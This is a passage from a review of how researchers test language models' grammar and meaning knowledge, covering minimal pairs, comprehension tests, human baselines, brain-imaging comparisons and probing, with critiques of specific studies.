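A model's failure is good evidence that it lacks a rule if it succeeds on items that make all the same demands apart from that rule. For example, the one set in the table that did not improve contains pairs such as "The women who admired Alice hurt themselves" and "The women who admired Alice hurt herself", where the model must match the reflexive to "women" rather than the nearer noun "Alice". The GPT-2 model trained only on web text got 98.8 per cent of pairs right when a reflexive had to match its noun in number, and 96.5 per cent when it had to match in gender. So the model had learned the reflexives, and comparing probabilities worked on sentences containing them. Yet on sentences with a relative clause, all 11 models in the experiment scored between 44.9 and 51.9 per cent. These small models had almost certainly not learned how to choose between the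 two nouns, although larger ones may have.

The evidence that a model lacks some knowledge is stronger if the model fails under two methods. Song and colleagues found that models tend to make different errors when researchers ask them questions than when researchers compare the probabilities they assign to strings. A badly worded question will not affect string probabilities, and a rare word that lowers a sentence's probability may not affect the model's answer to a question.

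Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, tested a model only by asking it questions. They gave each of 26 prompts three times to o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025, at its highest reasoning effort. It correctly counted the letter "r" in "strawberry" and worked out what several pronouns referred to. It also handled "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which is grammatical if "dog" can be a verb meaning "follow" (dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs).

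The model then failed on "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts", which uses an invented word for both alien creatures and the action of pleasing. Murphy and colleagues count the string as ungrammatical because it follows the pattern of the dog sentence but has an extra word at the end. The model accepted it, along with a version that had three extra words. It also missed the fault in "More women have finished university than he has", which sounds fine but makes no coherent comparison, and accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb for the nurse.

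The dog sentence is a useful control because it shows that the model understood the question and could analyse a sentence of this shape. But the glart string differs from the dog sentence in both word and length. To find out which difference caused the failure, Murphy and colleagues would have needed to test the six-word string with "dog" and the five-word string with "glart". The intended answer also changed, from "yes" for the dog sentence to "no" for all the strings the model got wrong, so a model with a bias towards "yes", like those that Dentella and colleagues tested, would give the same answers whatever it knew.

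This bias cannot explain o3-mini's results when it had to write an ungrammatical sentence. Asked for a complex one, it wrote a sentence that was strange in meaning but grammatical, although according to its reasoning the sentence contained ungrammatical phrases. This is good evidence that the model could not reliably describe its own sentences, but since the sentence was grammatical, it does little to show that the model lacks grammar. Another time, the model gave "Who did who see?" as an example of a violation, and Murphy and colleagues marked this as wrong because people do ask such questions. Many syntacticians would agree with the model's answer, since they have long used the very similar "What did who see?" as an example of an ungrammatical question.

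Futrell and Mahowald admit that the glart item they chose for their reply is especially fanciful. They object that the question does not explain how the verb works, that many people would be confused by it, and that a model may use a different system to answer explicit questions about language than to write ordinary text. Song and colleagues' results support the last point. The first objection is less convincing, because the dog sentence, which Murphy and colleagues asked about just before, suggests how the invented verb should work.

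Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer in Futrell and Mahowald's own trial, but this does not settle the matter because Claude was answering a different question from the one that o3-mini got wrong. The published prompt has six words, but Futrell and Mahowald quote the string as "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts", which has five. On the pattern of the dog sentence, their string is ungrammatical for a different reason, since its main verb is "glarts" and a plural subject needs "glart".

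Murphy and colleagues take their results as a sign that deep learning is reaching a limit in how it combines words into structures. One small model's answers to 26 prompts are not enough to support that conclusion, because models differ widely in how well they analyse sentences explicitly. Jason Pohl reported for the University of California that Gašper Beguš and his team asked Llama 3.1 and several versions of ChatGPT to analyse and diagram 120 complex sentences. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, was far better than the others at drawing the diagrams. When Murphy and colleagues asked o3-mini to diagram the sentence about the doctor and the nurse, it added a second "met".

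## Do good scores on meaning tasks show knowledge of meaning?

A model can prefer the grammatical sentence in every minimal pair without knowing what either sentence means. Researchers test meaning with other kinds of items:

- In an inference test, such as HANS, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.
- A plausibility test describes a situation and offers two continuations, only one of which fits. After "Ana filled the cup", for example, "The cup is full" fits and "The cup is empty" does not.
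- A comprehension test gives a model a short text and a question about it.
- A construction test checks whether a model grasps meaning that comes from the pattern of a sentence. "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma would be harder, although no word in it means "harder".

### Meaning and world knowledge

Knowledge of meaning is harder to isolate than knowledge of grammar. The two sentences in a good minimal pair express the same message, but a meaning test has to offer two different messages, and one may be more likely regardless of the text. A model asked who did the chasing in "The cat that the dog chased meowed" could ignore the sentence and answer from knowing that dogs chase cats.

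Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, measured how much models rely on such knowledge. They wrote 360 sentences with one to six clauses nested inside one another, such as "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over". Half of the sentences describe likely events. The other half have the same structure but pair each noun with verbs that suit a different one, so that doctors deliver mail and mailmen prescribe medicine.

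When asked simple questions about who did what in sentences with one nested clause, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) got 99.2 per cent right for likely events and 95.4 for unlikely ones. With six nested clauses, it got 80.9 per cent right for likely events and only 43.0 for unlikely ones. The structure was the same for both, so the difference must come from the content. Once the structure became hard to follow, the model apparently relied on what usually happens. When it reasoned before answering, the scores for six clauses rose to 94.6 and 91.9 per cent, nearly closing the gap.

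The researchers emphasise this model's median gap of 26.8 points, but their breakdown by difficulty shows large gaps only on the simple questions. On questions about chains of events, the model did badly on both kinds of sentence.

### Simple sentences about kissing and deceiving

Dentella, Günther and colleagues had asked OpenAI models to judge whether 80 sentences were grammatical, and critics called this an unusual task for a language model. The group therefore tested comprehension in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2024), asking chatbots to answer questions about a text, something they do every day.

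The researchers wrote 40 items with common verbs, personal names instead of pronouns, and no negation. In one item, the statement "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" is followed by a question about whether Mary deceived Lucy. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the items and "no" for the rest. The researchers put each question to seven chatbots three times with no limit on answer length and three times with a request for a one-word answer. They did most of this testing in December 2023. They also tested 400 people, each of whom answered half of the questions three times.

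On average, the seven chatbots did no better than guessing, but this average is not very informative because it combines Google's Bard, which did worse than guessing, with GPT-4, which got 83 per cent right. People got about 90 per cent right, and 51 of the 400 made no mistakes. The chatbots also sometimes changed their answers when asked again, which people rarely did. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lack a real understanding of language.

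Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, disputed this after retesting people and models on the same items. They point out that 40 per cent of the questions concern kissing, hugging or greeting, which are usually mutual. One item states that "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly" and asks whether Molly was kissed. The intended answer is "no", but a reader might reasonably assume that Donna kissed her back. People made more errors on these items than on the others, and so did Bard and Gemini, the weakest models.

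Goldberg and colleagues also suspected that people had done well because they could look back at the text. In their experiment with 120 people, those who saw the text and question together got 85.2 per cent right, and those who could not reread the text got 73.0 per cent. They consider the test without rereading a more natural test of comprehension, but it seems a less fair comparison with models, because a language model can draw on the whole text while it answers.

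They also rescored the longer answers and judged that a quarter of the original marks were too harsh or wrong. Some of these changes are debatable. In one reply they defend, Llama 2 correctly answers that Mary was not kissed, but wrongly explains that "kissed by" marks the person named before it as the one doing the kissing.

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, tested three later models and 40 speakers of each language on the items. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for English. The first column combines both answer formats for the models, and the other two cover only one-word answers.

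| Who answered | Dentella and colleagues | Goldberg and colleagues | Moskvina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 85 (73 without rereading) | 94 |
| Falcon-180B | 66 | 76 | |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 81 | |
| GPT-4o | | | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | | | 75 |
| Grok-3 | | | 91 |
| o1 | | 100 | |

OpenAI's o1 answered every question correctly, so the English items probably can't distinguish between the best current models. An early version, o1-preview, had more trouble with sentences that readers tend to misread at first. It was the best model tested in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), but it got 78 per cent of the comprehension questions right.

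The scores of the three later models depend heavily on the language of the question. GPT-4o got 94 per cent right in Spanish and 59 per cent in Japanese, while people got 95 and 98. The questions mean the same in both languages, so a system that fully understood both should do equally well. *From Form(s) to Meaning* uses this idea to test whether a model's answers stay consistent across languages and paraphrases. Inconsistent answers do not prove that a model understands nothing, because a person who knows Spanish better than Japanese would also answer inconsistently.

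### Recognising a pattern and using its meaning

"The more I studied, the less I understood" is an English comparative correlative. The pattern means that two things change together, although none of its words has that meaning. It is a favourite example in construction grammar, a school of linguistics that treats pairings of form and meaning as the basic units of language.

Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics*, tested whether three families of models (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) recognise this pattern and whether they can use its meaning. To test recognition, they trained probes on the models' internal states. Some of the sentences differed only in word order, such as "The harder the two cats fight", which begins a comparative correlative, and "The harder two fight the cats", which does not. Others came from the web. The probes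 distinguished comparative correlatives from other sentences well, with at least 80 per cent accuracy on the web sentences from the middle of each network onwards.

To test meaning, the researchers gave the models a rule such as "The stronger you are, the faster you are", along with its counterpart about being weaker and slower. They then added that Terry is stronger than John and had the models fill the gap in "Therefore, Terry will be … than John". A model was right if it gave "faster" a higher probability than "slower". The models scored between 37 and 62 per cent, while guessing would score 50 per cent.

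The models mostly seemed to prefer certain words whatever the rule said. When the researchers swapped "faster" and "slower" in the rules, the right answer changed, but the smallest DeBERTa model kept the same word in 99.7 per cent of cases. The researchers tried to correct for such preferences by dividing each word's probability by its probability in a text that gave no clue to the answer. They concluded that the models still did no better than chance. This fits most of their results, but RoBERTa-large reached between 69 and 78 per cent with one of the corrections.

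The contrast between form and meaning in this study is also partly due to the methods. The probes learned from labelled examples, while the models completed the meaning test without any. The probes may also have picked up information that the models do not use.

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests nine constructions, including the comparative correlative, and scores answers as BLiMP does. Given "The harder you work, the stronger you become" and a statement about which of two people works harder, the model has to identify who becomes stronger. Three people answered each of 112 items of this kind, and the majority answer was always correct. GPT-5 interpreted most of the nine constructions correctly. Llama 3.1 70B failed on some of the nine, and small models trained on about as many words as a child hears did little better than guessing.

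GPT-5's result is less impressive than it looks, because a version of GPT-5 also wrote the test sentences. The researchers then kept only the pairs that a language model judged consistent in meaning. When people checked a sample of 896 items, the majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.7 per cent, so most of the items are sound. But the filtering may have removed items that GPT-5 would have got wrong.

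Oba and Sugawara also replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words in four of the constructions with invented ones. Llama's scores dropped sharply, though they stayed slightly above chance. In a 2006 experiment by Edward Kako, people could work out part of the meaning of sentences such as "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax". This suggests that people depend less on familiar words than Llama does, but nobody tested people on the invented sentences given to Llama.

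Two constructions can also share a form and differ in meaning. "I brushed my hair smooth" means that the brushing made the hair smooth. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same sequence of noun phrases, verb and adjective, but the burying did not make the scholars alive. In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) tested models and people on inferences from both kinds of sentence. On eight common constructions, GPT-4o got 88 per cent right, and o1 and people both got 90. On sentences that shared a form with one of these constructions but not its meaning, people got 83 per cent right, GPT-4o 58 and o1 46.

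A lack of world knowledge probably doesn't explain these errors, since any model of this size was trained on enough text to learn what burying does to people. Scivetti and colleagues suggest that the models learned the meaning of the common constructions from frequent examples such as "I made my hair smooth", and that the look-alikes have no equally typical example.

### Formal and functional competence

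In 2024, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues argued that researchers should distinguish between two kinds of linguistic ability. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. On this view, a model could write perfect English and still reason badly, so we could infer little about its reasoning from its fluency.

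Much of their evidence comes from studies of the human brain. Certain areas respond strongly when people read or hear sentences, but very little when they do arithmetic or read computer code. Some people who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what somebody else believes. These findings are strong evidence that the two kinds of ability are separate in people.

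The evidence about models is weaker, because it consists mostly of differences between scores. Futrell and Mahowald cite the comparative correlative as a case in which models mastered form without function. The best evidence of this kind comes from OLMo 2, whose developers published versions from different stages of training. Oba and Sugawara found that its BLiMP scores levelled off after about 50 billion tokens, while its scores on the meaning of constructions kept rising until the end of training, at 4 to 5 trillion tokens. A good grammar score therefore cannot stand in for a score on meaning. But the result does not show that the model has two separate abilities, since the meaning items may simply be harder.

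Some knowledge does not fit neatly into either category. To understand "let alone", a speaker has to know that it introduces the less likely case, which is a fact about English, but also has to reason about which case is less likely. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested models on stories about false beliefs and found that a model can also use knowledge of a word to do well on what looks like a test of reasoning.

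In these stories, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it while the first either watches or is away. A model has to predict that the first character will look in the new place after watching and in the old place after being away. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models on 192 versions of such stories. Some versions ended with what the character "thinks", and others with where the character goes to get the object. The word "thinks" made the models more accurate when the character had been away, but less accurate when the character had watched. Larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, so a researcher who tested only false beliefs would have seen what looked like steady progress in social reasoning.

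The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to say "thinks" when a belief may be wrong and "knows" when it is right. The models seem to have learned this pattern from text and applied it even to stories in which the character's belief was clearly true. So their success on false beliefs came partly from knowing something about the meaning of "thinks", and only partly, if at all, from keeping track of what the character had seen.

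Reasoning before answering helps models with nested clauses, but not with every kind of comprehension. "Some of the students passed" normally suggests that not all of them did, though it is literally true even if they all did. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that reasoning models recognise fewer of these implied meanings when they reason first, and read "some" and "or" more literally. This lowers a model's score only if the benchmark counts the ordinary reading, rather than the literal one, as correct.

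### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Some researchers argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning at all. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, made the best-known version of this argument in 2020:

1. The form of a language is the part that anyone can observe, such as marks on a page or sounds.
2. Meaning is the relation between a form and what a speaker wants to communicate with it. What speakers want to communicate usually concerns something outside language, such as a window that they would like somebody to open.
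3. Understanding an utterance means working out from its form what the speaker wants to communicate.
4. A model trained only to predict text receives forms and nothing else.
5. Nobody can learn a relation from examples of only one of the two things it connects. The model therefore cannot learn meaning.

They illustrated the argument with a story about two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies well enough to take the place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

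Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn some meaning if its training included more than form. Many current chatbots learn from more than text, including images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running computer code. The argument therefore applies to them only in part, although they still learn mostly from text.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied in 2024 that the text a model learns from is more than bare form, at least for reference (the link between a word and the thing it stands for). They draw on a tradition in the philosophy of language associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On this view, a person who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him by name, because a chain of earlier speakers connects that use of the name to the man. If ants happened to leave a trail that spelled "Aristotle", it would refer to nobody. The words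 in a model's training text come from real speakers, so Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model may inherit the connection.

This is a good answer to the claim that a model's words cannot be about anything because the model has never seen the world, but it works only if the model counts as a member of the community whose words it uses. Some philosophers think membership requires an intention to use words as others do, and it is unclear whether a language model has intentions. Reference is also only part of meaning. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms even though he could not tell an elm from a beech.

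Others deny that meaning is mainly a connection between language and something outside it. In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that speakers can define most words using other words. To use "justice" correctly, a speaker needs to know how it relates to "law", "fairness" and "crime", and a model can learn those relations from how people use the words. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue similarly, noting that "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists.

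This is plausible for "justice" but less so for "red" or "itch". Mańczak accepted that definitions must end in words whose meaning speakers have to take as given. Borchmann adds that it does not matter whether a model's mastery of these relations amounts to human-like understanding, but that is what Bender and Koller were asking.

Benchmark scores can test the octopus story's prediction that a system trained on form will fail when it has to apply words to an unfamiliar situation. Some tests create such situations with unlikely events, invented words or look-alike constructions, and the results so far are mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled unlikely events almost as well as likely ones when it reasoned first, but Llama 3.1 did much worse with invented words than with real ones. A model that passed all such tests would refute the prediction.

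Even perfect scores could not settle whether a model's words refer, because that depends on where the words came from, and two systems with different histories could give the same answers. Scores also could not change the mind of anyone who accepts the five steps above as they stand, because the conclusion follows from what meaning is and what the model was trained on, regardless of how well the model answers.

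## What does a comparison with people add?

A score of 80 per cent could mean that a model lacks some of the knowledge a test targets, or that a fifth of the items are unclear. To find out, researchers often give the same items to people and report their score as a human baseline. A baseline can show that the items are clear and that speakers follow the rule being tested. It also shows which of the model's errors people also make.

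### What goes wrong without a baseline

Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and other models to rate English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. Despite the title, the study had no human participants. Johnsen compared the ratings with the predictions of linguistic theory, which were always 1 or 5.

Some of the sentences contain two gaps. In "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?", the organization is both the one that got the money and the one you believed in. Johnsen labels "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" ungrammatical, but later writes that sentences like it should generally count as well formed. Many English speakers would surely accept it, and a few ratings from them would have settled which label was right.

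GPT-4's ratings matched the expected ones on 83 per cent of English items like "Which book did John read and Mary review?", but on only 29 per cent of the Norwegian ones. Without ratings from Norwegian speakers, we can't tell whether GPT-4 is worse at this construction in Norwegian or the sentences sound odd to Norwegians too.

Linguists' labels need the same check, since they are often based on one author's judgment. In 2013, Jon Sprouse, Carson Schütze and Diogo Almeida asked 936 people to judge sentences illustrating 148 contrasts from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. People agreed with the linguists on about 95 per cent of the contrasts. On a few, they reliably preferred the sentence the linguists had called worse.

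### Where people fall short

People also break rules they know. In Marvin and Linzen's 2018 study, for example, they scored 85 per cent on agreement. A critic who takes such errors as evidence that a model doesn't know a rule has to explain why they aren't evidence of the same thing in people.

Kyle Mahowald and colleagues write in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) that models are not perfect learners of abstract rules, "but neither are humans". *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring a nonhuman against an exaggerated view of what people can do. Researchers who assume that people would get everything right are open to this bias, and the obvious remedy is to collect a human baseline.

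A human baseline also depends on how researchers collect it. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lau and colleagues had people rate sentences alone, in a relevant text or in an irrelevant one. Putting a sentence in a text narrowed the range of ratings. So a sentence has no single human rating, and researchers should compare a model that sees it alone with people who also saw it alone.

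### Matching the conditions

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) takes the idea of a fair comparison from psychologists who study infants and animals. Infants who drop their toys may understand gravity but have poor control of their hands. When psychologists show them puppet shows, infants stare longer at an object that floats without support, as though surprised.

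A fair test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar, which made it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a human language.

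Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines similarly fair. His examples come mostly from image recognition:

- Researchers can give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat, too small for people to notice, can make a program label it a dog. When researchers made the changes work on programs that saw the image through a model of the human retina, the altered cat looked like a dog to people too, at least at a glance.
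- Researchers can give people the machine's limits. Some programs label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to pick from such a list chose the program's label more often than chance would predict.
- Researchers can give each a different task that suits it. People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Programs seemed to decline gradually, but they showed the same collapse when researchers selected the patches for the programs instead of for people.

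All three have counterparts in research on language. Hu and Levy cite a 2022 study by Hahn and colleagues, who degraded a model's record of the preceding words and found that it then handled complicated nested sentences much as people do. The human judges for BLiMP had to choose between two sentences, as the models did. In the dispute between Dentella's and Hu's groups, Hu's group in effect argued for testing people and models differently, using judgments for people and probabilities for models.

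Matching can go too far if researchers blame the test for every failure. As a counterexample, Firestone cites a study in which researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to say whether two shapes were the same or different. The task is trivial for people, but all nine networks performed at or near chance. People did better, so human limits could not explain the gap, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Firestone therefore considers the difference a deep one.

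### Nested sentences

The results of a grammar test can depend heavily on its conditions. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested Transformers on nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", where one subject and verb ("the man … holds") sit inside another ("the keys … are"). The models were nearly perfect on the inner verb when it directly followed its subject, but fell below chance when three words such as "near the cabinet" came between them. The researchers concluded that the models' grasp of syntax was brittle compared with people's.

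Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that the people in this comparison had received instructions and a good deal of training on the task, while the models had received neither. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) credits him with the more general objection that human participants routinely get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models often get only the test item.

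Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with example sentences, much less material than people had received in training. The models then did consistently better than the people had, including on sentences nested more deeply than any that had been tried on people. The prompt still helped when Lampinen changed its vocabulary and sentence structures, which suggests that the examples weren't just giving away the pattern of the answers. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may not have been above chance on the hardest sentences when they started.

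The last finding matters most for the original conclusion. If people need practice before they can handle nested sentences, a model's failure without practice does not show that it differs from people. Lampinen's results remove one reason for thinking that models can't process these sentences as reliably as people do, but they do not show that models process them in the same way.

### The same score from different errors

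A model and a person can each get 90 of 100 pairs right and still make different errors. If they miss the same ten pairs, they probably find the same things difficult. If they have no errors in common, they disagree about twenty pairs, and one may be using a method that the other is not. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) likewise distinguishes how many errors a model makes from whether they are the kinds of errors people make.

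In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) gave the sentences from Sprouse's study to a February 2023 version of ChatGPT, told it to act as a linguist, and repeated every item 50 times. When choosing the better sentence in a pair, ChatGPT was right 88 per cent of the time and people were right 89 per cent. But the correlation between ChatGPT's accuracy and people's accuracy on each pair was only 0.39.

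The researchers' statistical analysis suggests why. On a typical pair, ChatGPT chose the right sentence almost every time, while people did so about 96 per cent of the time. Since the overall scores were almost equal, ChatGPT's errors must have been concentrated in fewer pairs, which it repeatedly got wrong. It reliably preferred the sentence that linguists had called worse on at least six of the 148 contrasts, compared with three for people.

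Part of this difference comes from the study's design. The fifty runs of ChatGPT all come from one system, whereas the human figures combine the answers of many people. One person who answered the same question fifty times might also be very consistent. The low correlation is good evidence that equal scores can come from different errors, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT differs from any individual speaker.

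In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2026) gave six models and human speakers a version of the wug test, which involves forming the plural of a made-up noun such as "wug", in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The number of people who speak a language predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. This suggests that many of the models' errors are due to the amount of text available, whereas a child can learn to form plurals in a language without millions of speakers.

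### Graded ratings

Comparing a model's ratings of sentences with people's can show more than which sentence in a pair it prefers. Linguists regard "He seems to that Kim solved the problem" as ungrammatical but "Ginny remembered to have bought the beer" as only marginal. A model that rated both equally low could still choose the acceptable sentence in every pair. To match people's ratings, it would also have to rate the sentence about Ginny much higher than the one about Kim.

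Qiu and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the sentences in two ways. In one task, it compared each with a reference sentence, "Who said my brother was kept tabs on by the FBI?", which had a score of 100. In the other, it used a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how closely ChatGPT's results followed people's in each task, and how often ChatGPT and people each agreed with the linguists. The percentages are ranges because they depend on the statistical test.

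| Task | Correlation between ChatGPT and people | ChatGPT agreed with linguists | People agreed with linguists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating against a reference sentence | 0.69 | 73–91% | 86–92% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.72 | 75–95% | 87–93% |
| Choosing the better of two sentences | 0.39 | 88–89% | 91–94% |

In the first task, ChatGPT's ratings of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differed by 0.91 standard deviations, compared with 1.06 for people. On the seven-point scale, the differences were 1.12 for ChatGPT and 1.13 for people. Both tasks used the same sentences, so ChatGPT's smaller difference in the first task probably came from how it used an unfamiliar scale, not from what it knew about grammar.

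A correlation of 0.72 means that ChatGPT's ratings account for about half of the variation in people's ratings (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Because half of the sentences are good and half are bad, ratings based only on the linguists' labels, with no information about degrees of badness, would also correlate well with people's. The correlation among the bad sentences alone would be a stricter test.

Earlier models scored lower on a similar task. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, the best model that Lau and colleagues tested in 2017 reached a correlation of 0.53 with people's ratings, and BERT and a similar model later reached 0.70 to 0.74. These models were tested on different sentences from ChatGPT, so we can't rank it against them.

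Researchers have since extended the comparison to sentences whose acceptability depends on meaning. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) looks at generic sentences, which describe a whole category. People accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" even though very few mosquitoes do, partly because carrying malaria is distinctive of mosquitoes. On 64 such sentences, acceptability ratings from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B correlated at 0.82 with people's average ratings.

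The models also estimated how common each feature is in its category and how strongly the feature points to the category. Across models, the correlation with people's estimates of how common a feature is ranged from 0.38 to 0.85. This kind of comparison is more demanding than checking whether a model accepts a sentence, because it also tests whether the model accepts it on the same grounds as people. The results also show that a finding about one model may not hold for another.

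*Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) compares three OpenAI models' ratings of metaphors with how quickly people responded to the metaphors and how strongly their brains reacted, as well as with human ratings. The models followed the instructions that people had received. Their ratings of how familiar a metaphor was predicted both measures about as well as human ratings did. The two smaller models did worse on Italian metaphors, and on two Italian datasets their ratings showed no relation to people's.

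Researchers usually average ratings over many people, which removes individual quirks. A high correlation with the average therefore does not mean a model is like any one person. To interpret the correlation, we also need to know how well one group's average ratings predict another's, because we can't expect a model to do much better than that.

### Can a test for people measure competence in a model?

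Similar errors and ratings matter less if a test cannot measure the same thing in people and in models. In *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, Callegari and Simonsen (2026) argue that tests of competence cannot do this. Linguists designed these tests to find out what human speakers know, but language models acquire language through different mechanisms and do not have competence in the human sense. Similar results therefore do not imply a similar process, just as birds and airplanes both fly but by different means. Callegari and Simonsen accept tests of performance as measures of how models behave, but object to conclusions about competence.

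Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) warn against assuming that a model that does well on a task has the broader abilities of people who do well on it. *Stop evaluating AI with human tests* (2026) argues that psychologists calibrate a test to a particular human population, so nobody knows what it measures in a model until somebody has checked.

Futrell and Mahowald counter that linguists already infer competence from behaviour when they study people. Linguists collect judgments, control for length and plausibility, and work out what knowledge would explain the results. Futrell and Mahowald see no reason why the same procedure should fail for a neural network. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the mistake of denying that a model's way of solving a problem is real competence merely because people solve it differently.

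The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "competence". If the word means the human capacity for language, including the way people acquire it, then models lack competence by definition and no test could show otherwise. If it means knowledge that a system has and uses, then how the system learned it is a separate question. The airplane comparison does not support Callegari and Simonsen under this second meaning, because an airplane flies without flapping its wings.

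They are on firmer ground about how much a single result can show. An adult English speaker who rejects "The keys is on the table" almost certainly applies the agreement rule elsewhere, because we know a great deal about what English speakers have in common. We can't assume this of a model. BabyBERTa, for example, usually got agreement right only when the subject was next to the verb. Inferring competence from behaviour is therefore possible for models, but it takes more evidence, from more constructions, than it does for people. (If models have no separate competence and performance, as Katzir has argued, their behaviour should be an even more direct guide to what they know.)

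### Comparing models with brains

Researchers can also compare models with people's brain activity as they read. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) tested whether models and brains represent who did what to whom in a similar way. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, to scan 30 people as they read 108 sentences four times each.

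The sentences came in six sets of 18, and sentences within a set shared most of their words. One set included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and versions with the roles swapped, such as one in which the director brought the cameraman to the equipment. A system that considered only which words appeared would treat these sentences as nearly the same.

For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar the sentences were in each computer model, then calculated the correlation between the two measures. A separate group of 502 people rated how similar in meaning the sentences were. The table shows the results for the 918 pairs within sets, where the words are mostly the same and structure matters most.

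| What produced the similarities | Correlation with activity in the brain's language areas | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Five Transformer models, averaged | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Diagram of the relations between words | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Word meanings sorted by role (who did it, to whom, where) | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, when asked to rate similarity | | 0.84 |

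A negative correlation means that a model tends to treat sentences as similar when the brain's responses to them differ. Fodor and colleagues conclude that the brain is highly sensitive to who did what, and that Transformers do not combine this information into a representation of the whole sentence as the brain does. They stress that Transformers may still encode and use this information. GPT-4's ratings, which were closer to people's than any other method's, suggest that GPT-4 does.

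The evidence for a difference between brains and Transformers is fairly weak. The best correlation between a model and brain activity was only 0.07, though brain scans are noisy. People's ratings of the sentences had almost no correlation with the brain activity, so matching the scans is not a reliable sign of understanding a sentence as people do. The ratings came from different people doing a different task, which may explain some of the mismatch. The model that matched the brain best also relied on GPT-4, a Transformer, to label the roles.

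In comments that *eLife* published with *When word order matters*, reviewers raised further problems. One noted that a Transformer did best when the comparison covered all 5,778 pairs and not only those within sets. The same reviewer pointed out that correlations for the models with explicit structure were strongest in the brain's visual areas, so they might partly reflect how the sentences looked on the screen. Some models' correlations also switched between positive and negative when the researchers changed how they calculated similarity.

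## Can looking inside a model settle what it knows?

Two systems can get the same score, and even make similar errors, while working in different ways. Comparing models with brains was one attempt to address this problem, but brain scans are noisy and hard to interpret. A language model's internal states are much easier to study because researchers can record and change any number in them. They can train a probe to read a linguistic property from the states, or use a causal intervention to test whether the property affects the model's output.

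### Building and scoring a probe

A Transformer processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for every word. To build a probe, a researcher runs sentences through a trained model, records the lists from one layer and labels each word with a property such as its part of speech. The researcher then trains a small program, the probe, to predict the labels from the lists without changing the model, and tests it on new sentences. According to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), researchers usually keep probes small so that the probes pick up what the model has already computed and do not "dig" for it.

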